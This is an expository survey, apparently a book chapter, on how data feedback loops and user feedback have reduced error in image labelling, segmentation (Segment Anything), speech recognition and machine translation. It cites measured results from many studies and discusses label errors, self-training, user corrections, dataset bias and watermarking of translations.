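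Many of these errors come from how ImageNet's creators built it. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), they searched for photographs using a term, then asked workers whether that one term fitted. The workers were not experts, though ImageNet includes 24 breeds of terrier. They were also told to ignore anything else in the picture. One photograph carried the label "Saharan horned viper" until Volkov and colleagues traced the image to a wildlife biologist in Utah. It shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical.

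Volkov and colleagues then tested ten models, leaving out the photographs with no valid label. The best was EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, with a top-1 error of 8.7% on the old labels and 8.6% on the new ones. The old labels stop being informative at about the error the best networks have reached, because 4,150 of the 48,114 photographs in the test (8.6%) had a wrong original label. A model that named every photograph correctly would still have an error of at least 8.6% on the old labels.

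EVA-02 reached that level partly by repeating the labels' mistakes. About 43,940 of its answers matched the original labels. It was right on about 97% of the photographs whose original label was valid, which accounts for at most 42,570 of those matches. On at least 1,370 photographs, it gave the same wrong answer as the label, probably because the training labels came from the same process and contain the same confusions.

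General-purpose models that process both images and text do much worse on this test, but they depend less on how ImageNet was labelled. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an error of 27.5% on the old labels and 22.4% on the new ones. On the 2,763 photographs that each show a single category and originally had the wrong label, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 was right 36% of the time.

Earlier studies found fewer problems. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an estimate that 5.83% of the labels are wrong, and Volkov and colleagues list earlier estimates that 11% to 21.6% of photographs have several valid labels. Part of the difference depends on how closely annotators look. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to mark every object, then changed the rule because some objects were too small to identify without zooming in and guessing from context.

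Bad labels don't account for every remaining error. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a review of the errors that good models made on photographs with several valid labels. Nearly half were acceptable answers, but even the most advanced models made about 40% of their errors on cases that a human reviewer could easily spot.

A data feedback loop therefore needs to correct the test set along with the training set. Otherwise, a team could fix its training labels, get a better model and see its score fall, because the model no longer matches the mistakes in the test labels. Correcting the test set is slow, and people can't do it reliably alone. When Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators difficult photographs on which GPT-4o's answers differed from theirs, the annotators adopted the model's answer about half the time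 and kept their own the rest of the time, so the model could not have replaced them.

### Segment Anything: a loop for labels

Meta's Segment Anything project built a large dataset for segmentation, the task of marking exactly which pixels belong to an object. These markings, called masks, are slow to draw, and the web has no ready supply of them as it does of captions. Meta therefore had its model, SAM, propose masks for annotators to correct, and retrained SAM on the masks they produced (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023, *Segment Anything*).

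The people using SAM were paid annotators, and the pictures came from a company that licenses photographs, so customers' needs did not determine which failures came up. The loop therefore lacks deployment feedback in the strict sense, but it has the rest of the cycle.

In the first stage, annotators clicked on an object, SAM generated a mask, and the annotators corrected it with a brush and an eraser. Mintun and colleagues had first trained SAM on public datasets. During this stage, they retrained it six times on the new masks and enlarged the network. The average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds, and the stage produced 4.3 million masks from 120,000 images.

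In the second stage, the software filled in the masks it predicted with high confidence, and annotators added the objects it had missed. This added 5.9 million masks, and the model was retrained five more times. The time per mask rose back to 34 seconds because the remaining objects were harder. Labelling each object therefore takes longer as the easy cases run out, even while the model improves.

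In the last stage, SAM proposed masks without human help at each point of a 32-by-32 grid on each of 11 million pictures. Filters kept the confident and stable masks, about 1.1 billion. To check them, professional annotators corrected every mask in 500 pictures. 94% of the original masks overlapped their corrected versions by more than 90% (the area they share, divided by the area they cover together). Earlier studies had found an overlap of 85% to 91% between two people's masks of the same object.

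The data from each stage of data collection made the Segment Anything Model (SAM) more accurate on 23 outside datasets. But a model trained on one million of the images was about as accurate as one trained on all 11 million.

### Gains per round

*SAM 2* (2024) extends the task to following an object through a video and provides the clearest measurement of how much each round of such a loop adds. After each round, its developers trained a model on all the data so far, keeping the length of training fixed. The scores below, out of 100, combine the overlap of the masks with the accuracy of their outlines.

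| Data added | Objects labelled | Seconds per frame | Score on the project's own videos | Score on nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: public videos and SAM's pictures | | | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Round 1: annotators use SAM on every frame | 16,000 | 37.8 | 53.0 | 66.9 |
| Round 2: an early SAM 2 carries masks between frames | 63,500 | 7.4 | 58.8 | 70.9 |
| Round 3: annotators correct the full SAM 2 with clicks | 197,000 | 4.5 | 62.5 | 71.2 |
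| Masks made automatically | 451,700 | | 63.2 | 71.5 |

Labelling became more than eight times faster. Accuracy on the project's own videos kept rising, but on the other datasets nearly all of the improvement came from the first two rounds. Round 3 supplied more labels than the first two combined but added only 0.3 points on those datasets. A team that tested only on its own kind of video would have overestimated how much the third round improved accuracy on other data.

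*SAM 2* also tests whether the model's failures are better training data than random examples. Training on the 50,000 objects that annotators had corrected most gave a score of 66.2 on the project's videos, against 63.7 for 50,000 random objects. Training on all 190,000 objects gave 69.9. On the nine other datasets, the corrected objects' advantage shrank to half a point, and on a set of still-image tests they did slightly worse than the random ones. Selecting the corrected objects helped mostly on cases like those they came from, and it did not make up for using only about a quarter of the data.

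### When models do the checking

SAM 3 finds every object that fits a phrase, such as "yellow school bus". Its data engine checks whether each mask is good and whether any matching object is missing. People did both checks at first. Carion and colleagues then trained language models on those human verdicts to do the checking, so that annotators could concentrate on fixing masks that failed. The researchers retrained SAM 3 six times in that phase and seven times in the next. The resulting dataset has 5.2 million images and 52 million masks, and a second one, made without human annotators, has 1.4 billion masks.

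In a timed comparison on food and drink, a person working from scratch took 90 seconds for each pair of picture and phrase. Using SAM 3's proposals reduced this to 50 seconds with human checkers and 23 seconds with automatic checkers. Most of the time saved came from phrases that matched nothing in the picture, which make up 88.5% of the data. With automatic checkers, the time for those phrases fell from 71 seconds to 6. When the object was present, the time fell proportionally less, from 236 seconds to 152.

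Carion and colleagues measured how the new human-checked data affected a smaller version of SAM 3. Their score, out of 100, combines recognising whether an object is present with outlining it. Trained on existing public datasets, the model scored 23.7. Adding 1% of the new data raised this to 34.0, adding 20% to 42.2 and adding all of it to 45.5, so nearly half of the gain came from the first 1%. People scored 70.8. The full SAM 3 reached 54.1, about three quarters of the human score, on a slightly different version of the test.

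The engine also collected phrases for which an earlier version of SAM 3 had marked objects that weren't there. Training with up to 30 of these phrases per picture raised the combined score from 28.3 to 43.0. Nearly all of the improvement was in recognising whether the object was present, and the outlines hardly changed. This is strong evidence that training on a model's recorded failures can fix a specific kind of error, such as false detections.

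Automatic checking also helped SAM 3 adapt to a new subject. Carion and colleagues held back all food and drink data from training, then had SAM 3 label new food and drink pictures. Training on its unchecked masks helped a little. Once the automatic checkers removed the bad masks, the rest worked almost as well as human-corrected labels, and with enough of them the difference disappeared. This depended on mixing in an equal amount of the general human-checked data. Without it, every food dataset gave worse results, and the gap between automatic and human labels widened.

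## What lowered error in speech recognition?

In image recognition, most of the fall in error happened on a fixed public dataset. Speech recognition offers better evidence about feedback because companies recorded users of their voice services, and some published measurements of how much the recordings reduced error.

### From telephone calls to voice search

In 2007 Google opened GOOG-411, a telephone service for finding businesses. A caller said a city and then a business name, software turned the words into a search on Google Maps, and a synthetic voice read out up to eight results. GOOG-411 was the company's first speech recognition service, according to Google's *Goodbye to an old friend* (2010), which announced that the service would close that November.

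In *Deploying GOOG-411*, Bacchiani, Beaufays and colleagues describe a complete data feedback loop. Google saved the calls, transcribed them, retrained the recogniser's main components and deployed the new versions. The newest calls always formed the test set, and older ones moved into the training set. Google also decided against having human operators help with difficult calls, because callers behave differently when an operator is available.

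Over seven months, the share of business requests that Google's service correctly accepted rose by about 25 percentage points, at a setting where the rate of wrong acceptances was 10%. Retraining may not explain the whole gain, because Google was also changing the interface and fixing bugs, and each measurement used a different test set.

Separate experiments isolated the effect of data. The acoustic model, which matches sounds to units of speech, gained only 8 points from 64 times as many recordings. The language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is, gained about 18 points from 64 times as many transcribed calls, or roughly 3 points per doubling. But the best single source for the language model was text Google already had. A model trained on queries typed into Google Maps beat the one trained on the loop's own calls by 6 points, and combining both sources with business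 listings added another 5.

Schalkwyk (2010), *Google Search by Voice*, recounts Google's move from telephone calls to voice search on smartphones in November 2008. Search Engine Land's *How Google & Other Voice Search Engines Focus In On Your Voice* later reported a company figure of 8% error, down from about 25% a couple of years before. Deep neural networks spread during the same period, so user recordings can't account for the whole drop. People's searches also change over time, and *Empirical Exploration of Language Modeling for the google.com Query Stream* found that adding more past queries eventually brought diminishing returns and could make recognition slightly worse.

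### The same model with more hours

*Deep Speech 2* (2015), which describes a recogniser built at Baidu, better isolates the effect of the amount of training data. The researchers trained one 68-million-parameter design on random samples of different sizes from their English recordings.

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate, ordinary speech | Word error rate, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
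| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

The first tenfold increase in data removed 53% of the error on ordinary speech, and the second removed 39%. The second step implies a power-law exponent of about 0.21, lower than the 0.3 that Hestness and colleagues later measured for wrong characters. More data also reduced the error on noisy speech, but it remained between 1.6 and 1.75 times the error on ordinary speech at every dataset size.

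About half of the hours came from people reading aloud. Public collections of telephone conversations supplied another 2,300 hours. An automatic process produced a further 3,600 by cutting long recordings with unreliable transcripts into short pieces and filtering them. The filter reduced errors in the transcripts from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the pieces. None of this data was feedback from a deployed system. The Baidu researchers suspected that the variety of speakers, rooms and microphones mattered as much as the number of hours, but they lacked the labels to test this.

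### How unlabelled speech becomes training data

A popular voice service records far more speech than people can transcribe. Self-training gets around this by letting a recogniser produce the labels:

1. Engineers train a strong recogniser on speech that people have transcribed.
2. The recogniser transcribes logged requests and gives each transcript a confidence score.
3. A filter keeps the transcripts whose scores are high enough.
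4. A new model trains on them as if people had typed them.

Chelba, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Large Scale Distributed Acoustic Modeling With Back-off N-grams*, trained a model on 110 million Google Voice Search requests (87,000 hours), keeping only those with a confidence of at least 0.8. They used it to reorder the ten best guesses of a recogniser trained on 1,300 hand-transcribed hours, and error fell from 11.9% to 10.6%. About 0.3 points of that drop came from the reordering step itself, since error fell by the same 0.3 points when they used the old model to reorder its own guesses.

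An hour of machine-transcribed speech was at least as good as an hour of human-transcribed speech, but returns diminished quickly. Going from 870 to 87,000 machine-transcribed hours lowered error only from 11.3% to 10.6%, even though the model grew along with the data. The new system was still less accurate than the recogniser that wrote the transcripts, which had an error of 9.8%. But when the new model reordered that recogniser's candidate transcripts, error fell to 9.2%, so that model had learned something the recogniser had not.

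The recogniser tends to assign low confidence to the requests it gets wrong, so filtering by confidence discards many of the failures that a feedback loop is supposed to learn from.

*Lessons from Building Acoustic Models with a Million Hours of Speech* (Parthasarathi and Strom, 2019) describes how Amazon trained a model on a million hours of Alexa recordings, chosen at random without filtering, alongside 7,000 hours that people had transcribed. A large "teacher" network processed each recording both forwards and backwards. For each moment, it gave a probability to each of 3,183 units of sound instead of choosing one. A smaller "student" network, which used only a little of the audio ahead of each moment, learned to reproduce those probabilities. Because the probabilities included the teacher's uncertainty, a doubtful recording did less damage than a wrong transcript would have done. Training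 alternated between these recordings and the human-transcribed ones.

The student made 11.6% fewer errors than the same network trained on the 7,000 hours alone. The improvement was larger where recognition was harder. Errors fell by 14.5% in one of the noisiest groups of recordings, compared with 6.7% in the quietest, and by 13.0% for non-native speakers, compared with 11.6% for native speakers. These are all relative reductions, and Amazon did not publish the error rates themselves.

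That is a small gain for so much speech. At an earlier stage of training, with the same computing setup, 100,000 unlabelled hours had reduced error by 7.8% and a million hours by 13.7%. The extra 900,000 hours therefore removed about 6% of the remaining error, whereas Deep Speech 2's last tenfold increase in labelled speech removed 39%. This may be partly because the student model, with only 24 million parameters, was too small to make use of more speech.

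In these studies, Google and Amazon both used recordings from deployed speech recognisers, but neither used feedback from customers about the recognisers' mistakes.

### Learning from corrections

Customers reveal mistakes when they repeat a request or edit a transcript. The largest measured success in using this feedback is Amazon's system, which learns from repeated requests how to rewrite requests and cut failed ones by more than 30%. Three months after its release, Ponnusamy and colleagues compared each rewrite with leaving the request alone, and found that 11.8 rewrites did significantly better for every one that did significantly worse. Amazon's method, which pools sessions across customers, proposed accurate rewrites 93.4% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a neural network trained on individual pairs of failed and repeated requests.

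A rewrite also changes the evidence that later versions learn from. Once Alexa replaces one request with another, the logs record customers' responses to the replacement, and Amazon no longer learns whether the original would now work. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* found that ignoring this leads, over time, to rewriting requests that should be left alone and missing others that should be rewritten. Its revised method evaluates each rewrite on its own performance and adds some randomness. It also adapted faster when customers' preferences changed.

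Edited transcripts are harder to learn from than they look. When Zhou and colleagues at Google trained a recogniser on every edit that users made, its quality collapsed. Many users were changing what they wanted to write, so the edited text no longer matched what they had said. The researchers then kept only edits containing one of 241 recent words, such as "mbappe", that the recogniser was likely to get wrong. Error on sentences with those words fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. Overall error rose from 4.4% to 4.6%, and averaging the new model with the old one brought it back to 4.4%. Most of the words that appeared at least 100 times in training lost all their errors. (The test sentences used a synthetic voice, because real recordings of such rare words are hard to find.)

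In the same study, refreshing the central training data without user corrections lowered overall error from 4.4% to 3.5% and error on the recent words from 17.5% to 16.6%. Adding corrections then lowered error on the recent words to 16.1% but left overall error unchanged.

Xiao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning of Large ASR Models in the Real World*, used corrections made on users' phones to train a speech recogniser. They gave extra weight to rare words that the current recogniser often missed. Error on sentences containing corrected words fell from 17.5% to 14.9%, compared with 16.9% without the weights. Overall error stayed at 4.4%, but only because they stopped training in time. Further training kept reducing error on the corrected words but increased it on everything else.

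### Whisper and the web

OpenAI's Whisper reached low error rates without user feedback. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web that already had transcripts. They tried to remove transcripts written by other recognisers, which they identified by signs such as all-capital text or a complete lack of commas. Self-training, by contrast, uses machine transcripts deliberately. They also used an early version of the model to find sources with high error rates, then inspected these by hand and removed the bad ones. The model's errors therefore guided the choice of data, but they were errors on the training data rather than failures that users had encountered.

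Whisper's main advantage was on unfamiliar speech. On clear audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech dataset, it had the same 2.7% error rate as wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser tuned on LibriSpeech. On 13 other tests, Whisper's error rate averaged 12.8%, compared with 29.3% for wav2vec 2.0. Radford and colleagues had not trained Whisper on any of the test collections, so its score was a better guide to how well it would work for new users.

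More training audio eventually stopped helping much in English. A medium-sized version of Whisper had an average English error of 30.5% with 3,405 hours of training audio in all languages, 14.4% with 13,621 hours and 10.9% with 54,486. Using the full 681,070 hours lowered it only to 9.9%. The model may have been too small or trained too briefly to use so much audio. It may also have had little room left to improve, since professional transcribers working without software were only a fraction of a point better than the largest Whisper model on 25 recordings. Across languages there was still plenty to gain, and error halved with roughly every 16-fold increase in a language's training data.

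### Was feedback necessary?

The best recognisers of 2026 make about half as many errors as Whisper. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* measures error on a mixture of speech to voice agents, parliamentary speeches and company earnings calls. In November 2026 it gave these results:

| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Alibaba Fun-Realtime-ASR (preview) | 1.7% |
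| ElevenLabs Scribe v3 | 1.9% |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.0% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.6% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 4.1% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v2 | 4.1% |
| Google Chirp 3 | 4.3% |

The ranking of speech recognition systems depends on the test. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on 12 datasets. The Decoder's *Cohere releases open source model that tops speech recognition benchmarks* reports that Cohere's Transcribe took first place on that leaderboard with an error rate of 5.42%, ahead of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2. Artificial Analysis' test ranked them the other way round, with error rates of 2.2% for Scribe v2 and 4.6% for Cohere's model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) covers a wider range of languages and reports an average error rate of 5.2% across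 60.

Recognition of clear, read speech has improved more than researchers once expected. Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 5.33% on LibriSpeech's easier test, slightly better than paid human transcribers, and its developers suspected there was little room left for improvement. The margins reported in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) imply an error rate of about 1.2%.

Deployment feedback does not seem essential, since the companies with the longest-running voice products have no clear lead. Amazon and Google had recorded voice requests for years, yet Amazon Transcribe equals Whisper Large v2 in the table and Google's Chirp 3 is slightly behind it. Google's general-purpose models did better. In an earlier version of the ranking, Gemini 3 Pro came second with an error rate of 2.9%, although Google had not trained it specifically for transcription, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs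 and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*.

This comparison doesn't establish how much feedback helps. A company may not use its assistant's recordings to train the service it sells to businesses. The ranking also doesn't show what each system trained on, so the leaders could have used a great deal of customer speech. But Whisper shows that a recogniser can approach human accuracy in English without feedback from users. Where researchers have measured the effect of feedback directly, it has mostly fixed particular errors, such as those on new names and on requests that many customers repeat.

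### Unequal error between speakers

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five companies had large amounts of speech data, so a large dataset doesn't guarantee similar error rates across groups.

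Koenecke and colleagues took their recordings of Black speakers from CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African Americans. Radford and colleagues used recordings from the same collection and measured error rates of 16.2% for Whisper and 35.6% for wav2vec 2.0. Error on this kind of speech has evidently fallen a lot. But their test had no matching group of white speakers, so we can't tell from it whether the gap between Black and white speakers has narrowed.

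Speech recognition can improve greatly for all speakers and still make more errors on some accents than others. Between Baidu's first Deep Speech system and its second, the error rate fell from 15.01% to 7.55% on American and Canadian accents and from 45.35% to 22.44% on Indian accents. Both rates fell by about half, so the rate for Indian accents was still about three times as high. Human transcribers also had an error rate of 22.15% on the Indian-accented recordings, but most of them were based in the United States, so their score may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the accent.

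Standard tests can miss recognition errors because they include little accented, emotional, noisy or conversational speech, which is known to be harder to recognize. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) evaluates 40 systems on these kinds of speech.

### When the users it fails stop calling

A data feedback loop can make these gaps worse, because people who get bad results have less reason to keep using the service. Suppose a voice service starts with 1,000 users in each of two groups, and fails on 10% of requests from the first group and 30% from the second. Each month, 5% of the remaining users in the first group and 15% in the second stop using it. After a year, 540 people remain in the first group and 142 in the second. If each remaining user makes the same number of requests, the second group's share of new training data has fallen from 50% to 21%. The overall failure rate has also fallen, from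 20% to 14%, even though the recogniser has not changed.

GOOG-411's records show how much the mix of callers can affect a success measure. Google tracked the share of calls in which the caller was connected to a business or received its details by text message. This share peaked just before the official launch, when Google had stopped advertising and most callers were "power users" for whom the service worked well. It dropped sharply at the launch, when curious newcomers arrived. Google Research's *Deploying Goog411* reports that repeat callers succeeded more and more often. Either better recognition or the departure of callers who kept failing would produce that pattern.

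Callers also learn to speak in ways the recogniser handles well. *Google Voice Search* describes a blogger who reported a 95% success rate with the new iPhone app, using a cadence perfected on GOOG-411, while friends and family got 60–70%. A recogniser learns little about how newcomers speak from recordings of experienced users like this blogger.

Amazon's method for learning from repeated requests has a related limitation. It relies on customers who keep trying until a request works. A customer who gives up provides an example of a failure but not its correction, and one who accepts the wrong song without complaint appears satisfied. The method also requires a minimum number of customers and interactions before it accepts a rewrite, so an error that affects only a small group of speakers may never meet the threshold, however often it happens to them.

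Parthasarathi and Strom drew recordings at random, which avoids the bias of a confidence filter and probably helped non-native speakers. But a random sample still includes only people who use the service. To get recordings from people who have stopped using it or never started, a company has to recruit them.

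## What lowered error in machine translation?

Machine translation improved first because engineers trained an existing method on more text, and then, around 2016, because they replaced the method. Companies such as Google and eBay also had many users reading the translations, so machine translation is a good test of how much user feedback contributed.

### More text for the old method

Many early commercial systems followed translation rules that people wrote by hand. Och (2005) describes a different kind of system, which Google entered in a US government evaluation that year. It learned from documents paired with their translations, known as parallel text.

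The usual design, phrase-based translation, had two main parts. A translation model, learned from parallel text, supplied likely translations for short runs of words. A language model then scored how natural each candidate sentence was. The language model needed only target-language text, which is far more plentiful than parallel text because nobody has to translate it.

In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google trained such language models on up to 2 trillion tokens (roughly, words). They also introduced Stupid Backoff, a scoring method that needs little computation. Its quality approached that of a more careful standard method as the data grew, much as Banko and Brill's weaker methods had caught up when given more text.

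The gain from adding data depended heavily on the kind of text. *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models* (Monz, 2011) cites gains of about 0.5 BLEU points for each doubling of news text and about 0.15 for each doubling of general web text. (BLEU measures overlap with a human translation.) At those rates, gaining half a point required doubling the news text or increasing the web text tenfold.

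### Google changes the method

In a neural translation system, one network converts the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a second network uses them to write the translation piece by piece. Early versions were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes skipped part of a sentence. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) reduced these problems with deeper networks, faster chips and a vocabulary of word fragments, which let the system build rare words from familiar pieces.

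They reported that the new system made 60% fewer translation errors than Google's phrase-based one. That figure is based on ratings, not a count of errors. People fluent in both languages rated translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), and the new system closed 60% of the gap between the old system's ratings and those of human translators. The last column below shows how much closer the ratings came to 6.

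| Languages | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to a perfect 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% | 31% |
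| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% | 25% |

Neither column is an error rate. The human translations scored well below 6, partly because raters disagree and don't always understand the source sentence, so human translators are a reasonable benchmark. But comparing against them makes the improvement look about twice as large as comparing against a perfect score does. For each language pair, the test used 500 isolated, fairly simple sentences from Wikipedia and news sites.

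A second experiment suggests that Google's private training data, which were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public datasets, do not explain the gain. Wu and colleagues trained neural models on 36 million public English–French sentence pairs and compared them with the best phrase-based system on the same public test. Raters gave the phrase-based system 3.87, the neural models 4.46 and human translators 4.82, so the neural models closed 62% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators.

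Wu and colleagues also tried training the models directly to raise their BLEU scores. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. A small improvement could have gone unnoticed in a sample of 500 sentences, but Google left this step out of its production experiments.

### Where the older method still won

The neural method needed much more parallel text than the phrase-based method before it worked at all. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained both kinds of system on larger and larger parts of the same English–Spanish collection. They also tested a phrase-based system with a large language model built from extra Spanish text. The BLEU scores below come from the full curve, reprinted in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018).

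| English words of parallel text | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with extra Spanish text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 1.5 million | 11.9 | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| 6 million | 18.2 | 22.2 | 26.9 |
| 24 million | 25.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| 96 million | 29.2 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 386 million | 31.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

The neural system overtook the plain phrase-based one at around 15 million words of training data, but needed about 190 million to beat the phrase-based version with extra Spanish text. The last doubling of the training data improved both the neural and the plain phrase-based system by 0.8 points, so the neural system's lead over the plain one did not grow.

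The two methods also failed in different ways. Koehn and Knowles gave the film subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") to German–English systems trained on other kinds of text. A neural system trained on software manuals and similar text produced "Switches to paused". A phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously useless. On legal text, the neural system trained on medical text scored 3.9 and the phrase-based one scored 10.2.

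Fluent errors are a problem for any feedback loop. Most people use a translation because they can't read the original, so they may not notice when a natural-sounding sentence has nothing to do with it.

### Scaling laws and large language models

Later neural systems improved predictably with more data. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found that the loss on test sentences fell as a power law in the number of training examples. Changing the network design, filtering the data or adding random noise barely changed the exponent, so a team could make up for somewhat worse data by collecting more of it.

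Back-translated data were an exception. To make them, engineers have a model translate human-written text from the target language into the source language. They then train on the resulting pairs, with the machine translation as input and the human text as output. Using these pairs in place of human-translated ones could significantly lower the exponent.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) gives a formula for the effect of model size, with separate terms for the network that processes the source text and the network that generates the translation. The formula accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the paper's data.

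General-purpose language models have since taken over much of the field. The change shows in the titles of the annual reports from WMT, the field's main public contest. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) cites the 2023 report, subtitled "LLMs are here but not quite there yet". *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) cites the next two, "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet" and "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets". Titles are weak evidence, but the last one is consistent with ordinary test sentences no longer separating the best systems well.

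Ranking the systems has also become harder. Many now generate several translations and keep the one with the highest automatic quality score. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that rankings based on automatic scores may favour these systems, so the official ranking uses human evaluation. Google's experiment with BLEU had a similar problem nine years earlier.

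### Star ratings on eBay

None of these gains required users to report mistakes. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) ran the most direct test of whether such reports would have helped, using data from eBay. Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site could hover over a translated product title to see the English original and rate the translation from one to five stars. eBay had collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles.

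Shoppers gave half of the titles five stars. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles, their average scores had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). For example, shoppers gave the translated title of a listing for bean seeds one star, while the annotators gave it an average of 4.66.

Kreutzer and colleagues suggest several reasons. eBay never told shoppers what the stars meant, so shoppers might have been rating the product, the photograph or the whole purchase. Some ratings may have been malicious. Even the annotators, who had written instructions, agreed with one another only slightly, which suggests that a string of product keywords is hard for anyone to rate. A star rating also applies to the whole title, so it gives the model no information about which word was wrong.

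The researchers then tried to improve a model that had not been trained on product titles. They trained it on the ratings in several ways and tested it on 1,000 titles.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as the reward | 28.19 |
| Random ratings as the reward | 28.19 |
| Imitating only the five-star translations | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |
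| Imitating all the rated translations | 34.47 |

Real ratings worked no better than random ones. The large gain in the lower rows came from imitating eBay's existing system, from whose translations the model learned how product titles look in Spanish. Selecting the five-star translations added almost nothing. Without the random controls, the gain would have seemed to come from user feedback.

Shoppers' behaviour was more useful. When someone searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles back into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, Kreutzer and colleagues compared its words with the original query. For example, if someone searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that used "cerradura", another Spanish word for lock, the query would show that the shopper's own word was "candado".

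Rewarding matches with the query raised the share of query words that appeared in the titles from the starting model's 46% to 68%. Imitating the logged translations without this reward reached 63%, so the feedback accounts for about 5 of the 22 points. It accounts for only 0.13 points of the 6.14-point gain in BLEU. As in speech recognition, feedback helped mainly with particular words. The method also needed ordinary training alongside the reward to keep the model from learning to output only query words.

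### Corrections from translators

Translators who correct machine output, a job called post-editing, provide a much better signal. They can read both languages, and each correction gives the model a complete, correct translation. They also edit to fix errors, unlike many of the phone users whose edits Google collected.

*A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2018) tested a system that updated itself after 29 translation students corrected its translations of patents. Over about 4,500 interactions, the updates significantly reduced the amount of editing needed. The system's uncorrected output also moved closer to professional translations of the same patents. The data feedback loop worked, though on a small scale and in a field with very repetitive language.

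Post-editing is slow, so researchers have looked for feedback that takes less effort to give. *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) has users highlight the correct part of a translation, and this feedback can arrive after a long delay. In simulations, it beat feedback on whole sentences by up to 2.6 BLEU points. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), people marked the wrong words in translated talks. This took much less effort than correcting them and still improved the model. Unlike eBay's star ratings, both methods show where the error is, but they still need someone who can judge the translation.

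### When translations return as training data

A translation service can also affect its own training data without anyone giving feedback. A website owner runs a page through the service and publishes the result. A crawler later collects the original and the translation, and engineers train the next system on them as if a person had translated the page. Free translation tools have been online since 1997, about when researchers began collecting parallel text from the web.

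Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, warned that Google's systems could learn their predecessors' mistakes from machine-translated web pages. They searched the code of web pages in Google's parallel text for signs of translation plug-ins. The share of material from pages with such signs was highest for Tagalog–English (50.6%), followed by Hindi (44.5%) and Galician (41.9%). The count missed any translation that someone had copied and pasted.

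Their solution was to mark translations so that Google could recognise them later:

1. The system produces 100 possible translations of a sentence.
2. A secret function turns each one into a string of ones and zeros that looks random.
3. The system picks a translation that has more ones than usual and is nearly as good as the best.
4. To check a document found on the web, Google applies the same function and counts the ones.

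In unmarked text, about half the digits should be ones. The chance of finding at least *x* ones among *n* digits is then

$$p=\sum_{i=x}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,0.5^{\,n}$$

For example, if 550 of 1,000 digits are ones, *p* is below 0.001, so the document is probably Google's own output. Venugopal and colleagues flagged documents with *p* below 0.05, a threshold that should wrongly flag about 5% of unmarked text.

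For French, the method caught 85% of the marked text and lowered the BLEU score by 0.2 points. A version that used sequences of three to five words instead of whole sentences, so that it could survive small edits, caught 77%. The watermark can identify only the output of a company that uses it, so it can't detect competitors' translations or pages published before it existed.

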